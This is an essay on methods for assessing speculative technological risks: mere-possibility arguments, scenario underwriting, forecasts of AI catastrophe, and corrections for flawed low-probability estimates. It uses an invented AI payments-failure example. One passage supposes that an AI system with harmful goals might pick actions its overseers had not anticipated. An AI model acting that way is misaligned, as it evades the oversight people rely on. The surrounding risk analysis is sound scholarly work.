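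For the fourth step, Hansson uses three signs of seriousness: novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance. His example is a genetically altered earthworm that would aerate soil better and eventually replace the common earthworm. He thinks that even if scientists had answered every specific worry, people could reasonably refuse to release it because it might have effects nobody had thought of. The worm is new, it would spread, and the old ecosystem might be impossible to restore. A bridge has none of these features. Hansson adds that economic systems are arguably as hard to restore as ecosystems.

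The last step is hypothetical retrospection (Hansson, 2007), in which decision-makers imagine that a particular future has arrived and judge their decision from that point, using their present values and only what they knew when they decided. This differs from predicting regret. People who decline to invest in a risky company may regret it when the shares soar, but they can still think they decided correctly.

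In another of his examples, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, and no fire breaks out. The owner can still defend the purchase because there might have been one. If there is a fire, the owner may wish the building had sprinklers, but can still defend not buying them. Sprinklers cost much more, and if there had been no fire, which was far more likely, they would have used up money needed for other investments.

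For each option, decision-makers should look for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. They should choose an option that is acceptable in every future, if there is one. Otherwise they should choose the option whose worst failing is mildest. If *f(a, v)* measures how badly option *a* violates moral requirements when seen from future *v*, they want the option with the smallest value of

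*max<sub>v</sub> f(a, v)*.

*f* already reflects whatever the decision-makers knew about probabilities, so they can defend having ignored an extremely improbable disaster, even in the future where it happens. The rule therefore does not require them to avoid the worst outcome no matter what they must give up, although it may seem to.

### The procedure applied to the payments failure

In the invented payments example, the case against agents is a negative argument, but we can quickly find possible benefits too. Besides catching fraud, agents might reroute payments when one bank's systems break down, or stop an attack that moves too fast for human staff.

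For the scientific check, researchers could give agents built on the same model the same misleading data and see whether they make the same mistake. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England has examined how markets might be affected when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, according to Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. These reports support the idea that agents may act in unison, but they are weaker support for the rest of the scenario, because wild price swings are not the same as payments stopping for days.

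In the test of alternative effects, agents' ability to reroute payments around one broken bank matters little, because it would not help if every bank's agents failed. Their ability to stop a fast attack on the whole payment system matters much more. If agents are as likely to prevent a national stoppage in this way as to cause one, the argument against them fails.

The test of alternative causes needs some care, because payments could stop even if no bank used agents. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports a warning from the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, that AI models are getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Criminals could use such a model against any bank. But that threat will remain after the banks adopt agents, so a joint failure would add another way for payments to stop. To defeat the argument, a defender of agents has to show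 that they remove at least as much danger as they add, or that whatever the banks would use instead is just as likely to fail everywhere at once.

The banks might well use ordinary software from a single supplier, and one faulty update could then stop them all. Dependence on a shared supplier is therefore a risk with ordinary software as well as with agents. Agents may be different because they choose their own steps, which could make a joint failure harder to foresee and reverse. This leaves a narrower argument against agents that share a model and that staff cannot quickly replace.

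For this test, the assessor has to define the harm as a stoppage from any cause. If the definition covers only stoppages caused by agents, the harm cannot happen without agents, and the argument passes automatically.

The signs of seriousness are mixed. Payments agents are new and would operate inside a complex economy, but the stoppage would affect one country and last only days.

For the final step, a regulator could compare three options, looking back from the same date five years later:

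| Option | Future in which it is hardest to defend | Best available defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban payments agents | Other countries use agents safely for years and lose less money to fraud | Nobody could rule out a joint failure at the time |
| Allow them without conditions | The agents fail together, and an inquiry finds that the regulator knew the banks shared a model | The failure seemed improbable |
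| Allow them, but require a $30 million manual fallback | The agents fail together, and the fallback can handle only half the payments | A complete backup would have cost too much to justify in advance, like the sprinklers |

The fallback looks easiest to defend, and if the agents never fail, the regulator can justify it in the same way as the unused fire alarm. The ban could also outlast the reasons for it, as other precautions have. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. According to *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, many still had a lifetime bar in 2020, although better blood tests meant it no longer provided any extra protection.

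### The procedure applied to a hopeful claim

Supporters of rapid AI development also use arguments that rest on mere possibility. They may say, for example, that more capable general-purpose AI could find cures for most cancers, so governments should not slow its development.

One opposing possibility is that a model helps someone design a biological weapon. For the scientific check, medical researchers can find out which stages of drug development take the most time. If patient trials take most of that time, a model that only speeds up drug design will bring cures forward by less than its supporters hope.

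The argument for developing AI quickly because it might produce new cures can be tested against the possibility that it might also produce biological weapons. A model with enough biological capability to design new cures may also be able to design new diseases. If new diseases are at least as plausible as the cures, and preventing them is at least as urgent as finding cures, the argument for speed fails, although that alone does not justify a halt.

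The test of alternative causes works much as it did for seawater. Cures might come from specialised AI tools that do little besides predict how molecules behave, or from laboratory work that uses no AI. Supporters therefore need to explain why the cures require a more capable general-purpose model. They may have a good answer. For example, a general model could plan a whole research programme, while a specialised tool can only help with part of it. That would support a narrower argument, for using general models in cancer research.

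The three signs of seriousness are less even-handed, because Hansson proposed them for deciding when to worry about unknown dangers and lists no equivalent signs for unknown benefits. An assessor who wants to treat both equally should also consider how far a benefit would spread and how long it would last. A cure for cancer, for example, could help people everywhere for centuries.

A government that did nothing to slow AI down would find that decision hardest to defend after an attack with a weapon designed with a model's help. The same would be true of a government that slowed all AI development if patients died waiting for a drug that the slowdown had delayed. A policy that restricted access to the most dangerous biological capabilities but let medical research continue would be easier to defend.

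### Where the method fails

Hansson did not want to bring probabilities back "through the backdoor", so under his tests an assessor only has to judge which possibility is more plausible. If nobody can tell, the possibilities count as equal. But a ranking is not enough when the stakes differ. Suppose a joint failure of payments agents is slightly more plausible than an attack that the agents would prevent, but the attack would do ten times as much damage. The attack cannot defeat the argument against agents because it is less plausible, even though most people would worry about it more. To correct this, an assessor has to estimate how much less plausible the attack is, which amounts to a rough probability.

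The rule about ties also makes it too easy for uninformed people to dismiss a warning. Someone who knows nothing about payments cannot rank any of the possibilities, so they could cite almost any imagined benefit against the warning. This is a good reason to do the scientific check before the tests.

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such arguments "weak and preliminary" because they consider only some of the possible effects of each option. He suggests treating them as a step towards fuller arguments. That fits the payments example, where the tests led to a narrower question about shared models but no conclusion about agents.

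The results also depend on who takes part in the search. Engineers will probably think of software faults, and fraud investigators will think of fraud. It may take a shopkeeper to point out that many customers no longer carry cash. *Human Enhancement and Technological Uncertainty* (Jebari 2014) includes an essay written with Hansson on "convergence seminars", in which members of the public discuss scenarios using an approach built on hypothetical retrospection. Inviting more people should produce a longer list of possibilities, but nobody can know when the list is complete. Hansson admitted in 2007 that he had no data on whether hypothetical retrospection helps people to agree.

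Finally, an argument can pass every test without showing how much anyone should spend. The central bank might have good reason to take joint failure seriously and still not know whether to pay for a $500,000 study or a $30 million fallback. To decide, it needs at least a rough estimate of how likely joint failure is.

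## Writing scenarios and estimating their likelihood

Even a rough estimate of how likely a speculative risk is requires a scenario, a description of the chain of events that leads from present conditions to the harm. Someone then has to judge how probable that chain is and how much damage it would do. *Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues, proposes giving the writing and the judging to different people.

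### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three groups: observed, imagined but never observed, and unimagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and if the event then happens, it moves to the observed group. They assume that events never move back, which holds only if people never lose or forget a recorded scenario.

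Their loss model comes from insurance. Total losses up to time *t* are

*X(t) = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>*,

where *N(t)* is the number of harmful events by that time and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Both are random. If events arrive at an average rate of *λ* a year and cost *ξ* each on average, the expected loss over *t* years is *λξt*. For the invented payments failure, a 1% chance over five years is a rate of about 0.002 a year. At $20 billion a time, the expected loss is $40 million a year, or $200 million over the whole period.

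An analyst can estimate the rate of observed events by counting them, but this doesn't work for events that have only been imagined. For these, an agency writes a detailed scenario and sends it to underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, to estimate its probability and cost. The agency adds the result to its running total and publishes both. It then repeats the process with new scenarios until another one would cost more than it is worth.

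The underwriters who estimate a scenario's probability should be independent of its writers, because someone who has spent weeks writing about a disaster may come to find it believable. Carpenter and colleagues worry that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to prohibit or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can accept a story as a description and still give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, in which this protection fails.

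### The terrorism-insurance exercise

The US government already does the first half of this procedure, writing scenarios, for terrorism insurance. Under a 2002 law, it shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Such attacks are too rare to provide much claims data, so every year the Treasury invents one and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and insurers have to work out their losses from the blast and the contamination.

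In the latest results, published by the U.S. Treasury in June 2026, an imagined attack in Newark, New Jersey, caused about $1.5 billion in insured losses. The 2026 scenario, which combined a physical attack and a cyberattack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, caused about $14.6 billion, mostly from the disruption of cloud services. The large conventional insurers would have received no government money after the Newark attack, but about $1.1 billion after the Ashburn attack.

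These totals are incomplete because the Treasury does not ask small insurers the question. It also leaves out liability claims, since it is hard to predict who would sue whom. Liability claims made up 12% of losses from the September 11, 2001 attacks, according to one estimate the Treasury cites.

The exercise is a good precedent for estimating costs. Insurers know which policies they have sold and where, so they can work out what a given bomb would cost them even if there has never been a similar attack. A central bank could similarly ask businesses how much they would lose if they could neither make nor receive payments for three days. But the Treasury does not ask insurers how likely the attack is, and their answers have not been tested against a real event. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the government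 has never certified an attack under the law or paid out any money.

The Treasury estimates likelihood with a commercial computer model of cyberattacks. In one set of 10,000 simulations, terrorists release ransomware that spreads by itself through a common operating system. The average insured loss was $239 million a year, but most simulated years had no loss. There was a 1% chance of losing more than about $3.3 billion in a year, and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $49 billion. Engineers use similar figures for floods, but they have long records of river levels, while the cyber modellers have only a few comparable cases, such as the WannaCry attack of 2017, and must fill the gaps with assumptions.

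### What the loss model leaves unproven

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the risk. If she happens to notice a share *π* of the imagined risk, her estimate falls short by *(1 − π)λξ*. With *π* at 0.2 and the payments figures above, she would count $8 million a year and miss $32 million.

But the proof compares her estimate with the speculators' estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters' rate is ten times too high and the true expected loss is $4 million a year, her $8 million is much closer than their $40 million. The model does allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures, but it assumes that they average out to zero. A sceptic would dispute that assumption, and imagined events provide no feedback to settle the dispute. The authors acknowledge this lack of a reality check and suggest that trying the method is the best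 way to find out whether it is useful.

The model also treats catastrophes as independent events that occur at a steady rate. In practice, several attacks may follow the discovery of one weakness, and a power failure may cause a financial crisis. An AI system with harmful goals might choose an action because its overseers had not thought of it. The paper therefore suggests keeping some scenarios secret, although secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking them.

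### Why detail misleads

Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" scenarios, rich in causes and context. Detail makes costs easier to estimate and can show where someone could intervene. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a poison but still needs a laboratory to make it, so the authorities could respond to a suspicious request by watching laboratories.

Detail also makes a story more convincing and less probable at the same time. Compare two descriptions of the payments failure:

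- Within five years, payments stop across the country for several days.
- Within five years, a faulty update to a shared AI model causes agents at the five largest banks to reject one another's transfers in the week before Christmas, the backup fails because it uses the same model, and payments stop across the country for several days.

The second description cannot be more likely than the first, because every case that fits the second also fits the first. It is easier to believe, though, because it explains how the failure happens. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more likely the conjunction fallacy. If one in four such failures would begin with an update, one in 50 would fall in that week, and the two details are unrelated, then together they make the second description 200 times less likely than the first.

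Taken literally, the Atlanta scenario has a probability of almost zero, because a bomber would have to choose that exact corner and hour. An underwriter could correctly report this and still tell the government nothing useful. *Dark Speculation* asks for a probability and a cost for the same narrative but doesn't specify which details matter. It would be better to estimate the cost of the detailed attack, and then the probability of any attack of that general kind.

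### A probability for the payments failure

For a general kind of event, an assessor can divide the route to harm into a few steps, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The figures here are all invented and cover five years:

| Step | Best guess | Range | Final result if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents control payments at the main banks | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.6% to 1.6% |
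| If so, a failure occurs that can spread between banks | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.2% to 3% |
| If so, safeguards act too slowly to prevent a stoppage of several days | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.25% to 2.5% |

The best guesses give 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. The lowest figures give 0.03% and the highest 12%, so the expected loss could be anything from $6 million to $2.4 billion.

Assessors have to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The safeguards may be too slow in only 5% of ordinary outages, but a failure that is already spreading between banks is much harder to stop. An assessor who used the 5% figure would get a final result of 0.25%, a quarter of the best guess.

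The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, but an assessor reaches either end only if she is wrong in the same direction about all three steps. If she is 90% sure of her range for each step, and her errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about 0.1% to 4%, a factor of 40. But her errors may well be related. An assessor who trusts bank engineers too much will probably underestimate both the chance that a failure spreads and the chance that safeguards are too slow, so the wider range is more realistic for her.

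Under the same assumptions, the median result is 0.6% and the mean is 1.1%, because a few high values pull up the average. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" in calculations like this, when the probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. That is a fair warning for describing the danger, since the true chance is probably below the mean. But a finance ministry working out an expected loss still needs the mean, because multiplying $20 billion by the median would leave out much of the loss from the less likely, higher values.

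The second step in the table has the most effect on the result, so testing whether agents built on one model fail together would narrow the range more than surveying banks' plans. Whether a central bank should act on the middle of the range or the top is a separate decision.

### Missing routes and missing steps

The 1% covers a single route to the harm. Payments could also stop because criminals took control of the agents, or because a data centre failed. If those routes had chances of 0.5% and 0.3%, and all three were independent, the chance of at least one would be

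*1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.997)* = 1.8%.

The total probability will be too low if the estimate leaves out a route to the loss, and too high if it leaves out a step that a route requires. For example, a $20 billion loss might also require that the central bank not provide emergency credit. If the bank would fail to provide it half the time, the chance of the full loss by the original route drops from 1% to 0.5%.

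Correcting an estimate by adding many steps can make a probable event look unlikely, because people rarely write down 0.99 even when a step is almost certain. For example, ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to 11%. The reasoning that connects the steps may also be wrong, which matters most when the final figure is very small.

### How well forecasters have done

Such a calculation relies on people's judgements, so it helps to know how good those judgements usually are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments on short-term questions.

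*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that tournament participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of their own type, and typically spent dozens of hours in total. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They could not wait for the outcomes of distant questions, such as extinction by 2100, so on those they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

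Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

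In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side in the debate materially changed the other's views. People who were methodically weighing shared evidence should have moved closer together, so the researchers suspect that participants looked for support for what they already thought, especially on questions too far in the future for events to prove them wrong soon. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

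Participants may also have disagreed about what counts as good evidence, and exchanging facts will not resolve that kind of disagreement. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a related study in which a concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted such arguments and expected great changes to come slowly.

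By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI progress, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
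| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the four results are closely related, so they are more like one large mistake than four separate ones. Forecasting also closed at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

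Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. People who did well on the questions were about as worried about the long run as people who did badly. The specialists' better record on AI progress is therefore little reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. In the payments example, a central bank could therefore collect several independent estimates of each step and take the median. It could also extend the trend in banks' use of agents, but it has no trend to extend for failures that spread between them.

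### Newer panels and models of misuse

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts agreed.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts this time, so their low figures in the 2022 tournament may reflect doubts about extinction in particular rather than about serious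 harm from AI. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

Experts also estimated that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians, a rough method, gives about a 16% chance by 2031. This is compatible with the 1% estimate for the payments failure because the panel considered every kind of accident and attack anywhere in the world.

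Experts answered some questions separately for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore partly disagree about how fast it will progress, which they can check much sooner.

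The survey also shows how a scenario's wording can determine whether an event counts. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

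Forecasts of misuse have a firmer basis when there is data on past losses, because forecasters can start from the existing trend even if they disagree about how much AI will change it. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

No such series exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so a modeller has to calculate the rate *λ* from estimates of its components. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky that few of the people who want to make a biological weapon know how, and that AI could supply the knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 1% of them try each year, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Then *λ* is 0.001 a year, and an AI model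 that tripled the success rate would raise *λ* to 0.003.

Experiments can measure part of this. In a 2024 RAND study that Carpenter and colleagues cite, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Such a result applies only to the multiplier for the models of that time. The number of would-be attackers and their success rate without AI remain guesses.

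### Whether governments should use such figures

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for public policy. They accept that forecasts may be useful to researchers and companies. But they argue that a government has to justify its restrictions to the people they burden, such as developers it forbids to publish their models openly, and that it can't do so with a forecaster's hunch.

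They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that past deaths involving AI are too few to establish a trend and concern today's technology, which is not what people fear. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI.

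That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

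They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their answers does not remove a bias they share.

This is a strong case against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. It applies less well to the payments example, where banks can test some of the steps and a central bank can publish its reasoning for others to criticize. Scoring forecasts is also less of a problem when the probabilities are larger. About 100 forecasts would usually be enough to expose someone who said 12% whenever the true chance was 1%, although 100 comparable dangers with known outcomes would be hard to find.

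One reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. The $30 million payments fallback, which would halve the expected loss, pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 0.3%. A government that judges the fallback only on expected cost and refuses to build it is acting as if the chance were lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this arithmetic and still object that nobody has good grounds for saying whether the probability is above or below 0.3%. But the threshold makes the question easier. A risk modeller quoted in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, because the probability matters only in relation to particular decisions. The central bank's range of 0.03% to 12% includes 0.3%, so the range alone doesn't show whether the probability is above the threshold. The bank would have to argue that the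 lowest values are unlikely, and critics would know to challenge that claim.

Other defenders of forecasting emphasize checking and updating estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress, and as a complement to scenario planning. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) likewise recommends assigning likelihoods and updating them as information arrives. This approach works for questions that will soon be resolved, such as how quickly banks adopt AI agents, but does little for estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100.

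Forecasters can also report ranges, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement. Lohn would also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against the danger, and how much they do not know. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has one. The evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. A star is "plausible" to the degree 4/6, which is everything except the evidence against it. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides, but that number would not show how much evidence there is for or against a star, or how much is unknown.

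An expert who gives the payments failure a 1% chance could mean that the evidence is 0.01 for and 0.99 against, with no ignorance. She could also mean 0.002 for, 0.198 against and 0.8 unknown, since the evidence for is still 1% of all the evidence she has. If she means the first, she thinks the question is settled, but if she means the second, her ignorance is a good reason to pay for research.

The method's results can depend heavily on what experts mean by their answers. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, combining their views gives 32% support for the catastrophe, because each expert adds evidence for it and neither has any against it. If the remainder instead represents certainty of safety, one standard rule gives about 4%. An analyst who did not ask which they meant could be wrong by a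 factor of eight. Lohn admits that the combining rules can give strange results, and that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities.

He also expects high plausibility figures to encourage stronger action on AI. Taking stronger action for that reason would often be a mistake, because someone who knows nothing about a danger has to give it a plausibility of 1. Acting on that figure alone would repeat the mere possibility argument with a number attached.

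## Checking an assessment that reports a very small probability

When experts conclude that a possible disaster has a one-in-a-billion probability, the chance that they have made a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion. Their assessment therefore looks more certain than it is. The uncertainty is easier to see when a central bank puts the chance of a payments failure between 0.03% and 12%, because the range is so wide.

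In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how this affects the final figure. They start from the premise that a report can only give the probability of disaster assuming its own argument is sound.

### The formula for flawed arguments

Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

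*P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)*.

Each term can be written as a product, as with the steps of the payments failure, which gives

*P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)*,

where the upright bar means "given". The report supplies only *P(X|A)*. Readers have to judge for themselves how likely a flaw is, and how likely the disaster would be if there were one.

Suppose the report gives one in a billion, and a reader puts each of those two chances at one in a thousand. Then

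*P(X)* = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001001.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. Reporting the disaster as impossible would set *P(X|A)* to zero, but the total would still be one in a million.

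The chance of disaster if the assessment is flawed is the hardest number to judge. A reasonable starting point is whatever the reader would have believed without the report. An arithmetic error in an engineer's safety calculation does not make a bridge dangerous, and the reader still knows that most bridges stay up. A new technology has no such record, so the one-in-a-million figure is also a judgement, although the reader can now see what it depends on.

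### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If mistakes in calculation have nothing to do with the other two parts, then

*P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)*,

where *T* and *M* mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and *C* that the calculations are correct. An adequate theory need not be true in every detail. Newton's is accurate enough for many purposes, though not for describing electrons in an atom.

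| Part | In estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth | A past failure | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | The law of gravity | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it | None available |
| Model | Which planets to include, and where each body is | Designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected one form of lithium | None available |
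| Calculation | Working out the path | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric | Wrong doses in 1–2% of hospital drug administrations; flaws in 11% of statistical results sampled from two leading journals; errors in about 88% of audited spreadsheets |

Ord and colleagues use the hospital figures to suggest a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. One safety argument for a particle collider needed around 30 steps. Even if the chance of error at each step were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

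They use retractions to estimate how often whole papers are seriously flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. It is a rough guide at best, because biomedicine differs from physics and many errors, such as a rounding error in a table, rarely overturn a paper's conclusion. The formula requires the chance of a mistake large enough to remove the reason for thinking the danger small.

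### Two objections

If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, a possible flaw in it is a reason to raise the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher. For middling probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the report exaggerated the danger, and for a reported near-certainty the estimate should be lowered. The correction also matters much less for larger figures. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would raise a 1% estimate to only about 1.1%, even if a flaw made disaster certain.

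The other objection is that nobody can remove all doubt, so the method would condemn every activity. Ord and colleagues reply that doubt can be reduced. Suppose two separate arguments each yield a one in a billion probability of disaster, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, the total probability of disaster is about two in a billion, compared with about one in a million for a single argument.

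The gain from a second argument depends heavily on whether the two arguments are independent. If both rest on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the total probability rises to about 1 in 10 million, fifty times higher. Two teams that use the same data or the same textbook theory may provide much less assurance than two independent arguments would.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

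### The assurances of 1999

Physicists have had to defend very small probabilities in public. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A magazine reader asked whether it might make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned that strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter, might form instead. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert every nucleus it met until it had consumed the Earth.

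The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues compared the gravity of a collision with the gravity needed to form a black hole. On a scale where 1 means a black hole, their deliberately generous estimate was 10<sup>-22</sup>. A measure of quantum effects was even smaller, and they called values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

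They also gave theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets were very unlikely, and pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Under the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, this evidence showed only that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below about one in 10,000. In the first version of the review, they called that "a comfortable margin of error".

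The physicist Adrian Kent criticizes this phrase in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. (His published paper gave the figure as one in 5,000, a copying error he corrected in 2015.) He suspects that the reviewers misread what the Moon's survival shows. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the same physics would have produced around 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving (*e*<sup>-1</sup>). Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but only weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance.

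Another team, from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used the rarity of exploding stars to get a bound of one in 50 million, and declared RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. This is the ordinary way to calculate expected loss, though the team's leader called the multiplication "absurd". Kent also calculated that matching British rules on radioactive waste would require an extinction risk below about one in a million billion per year.

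The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not a forecast, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. He complains that people offered the bounds as sufficient reassurance by themselves. After he objected, the Brookhaven reviewers tightened their bound tenfold, dropped the comforting phrases and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They had always regarded the theoretical arguments as decisive, and Kent did not try to refute those. He was more troubled that the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version of their assessment, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

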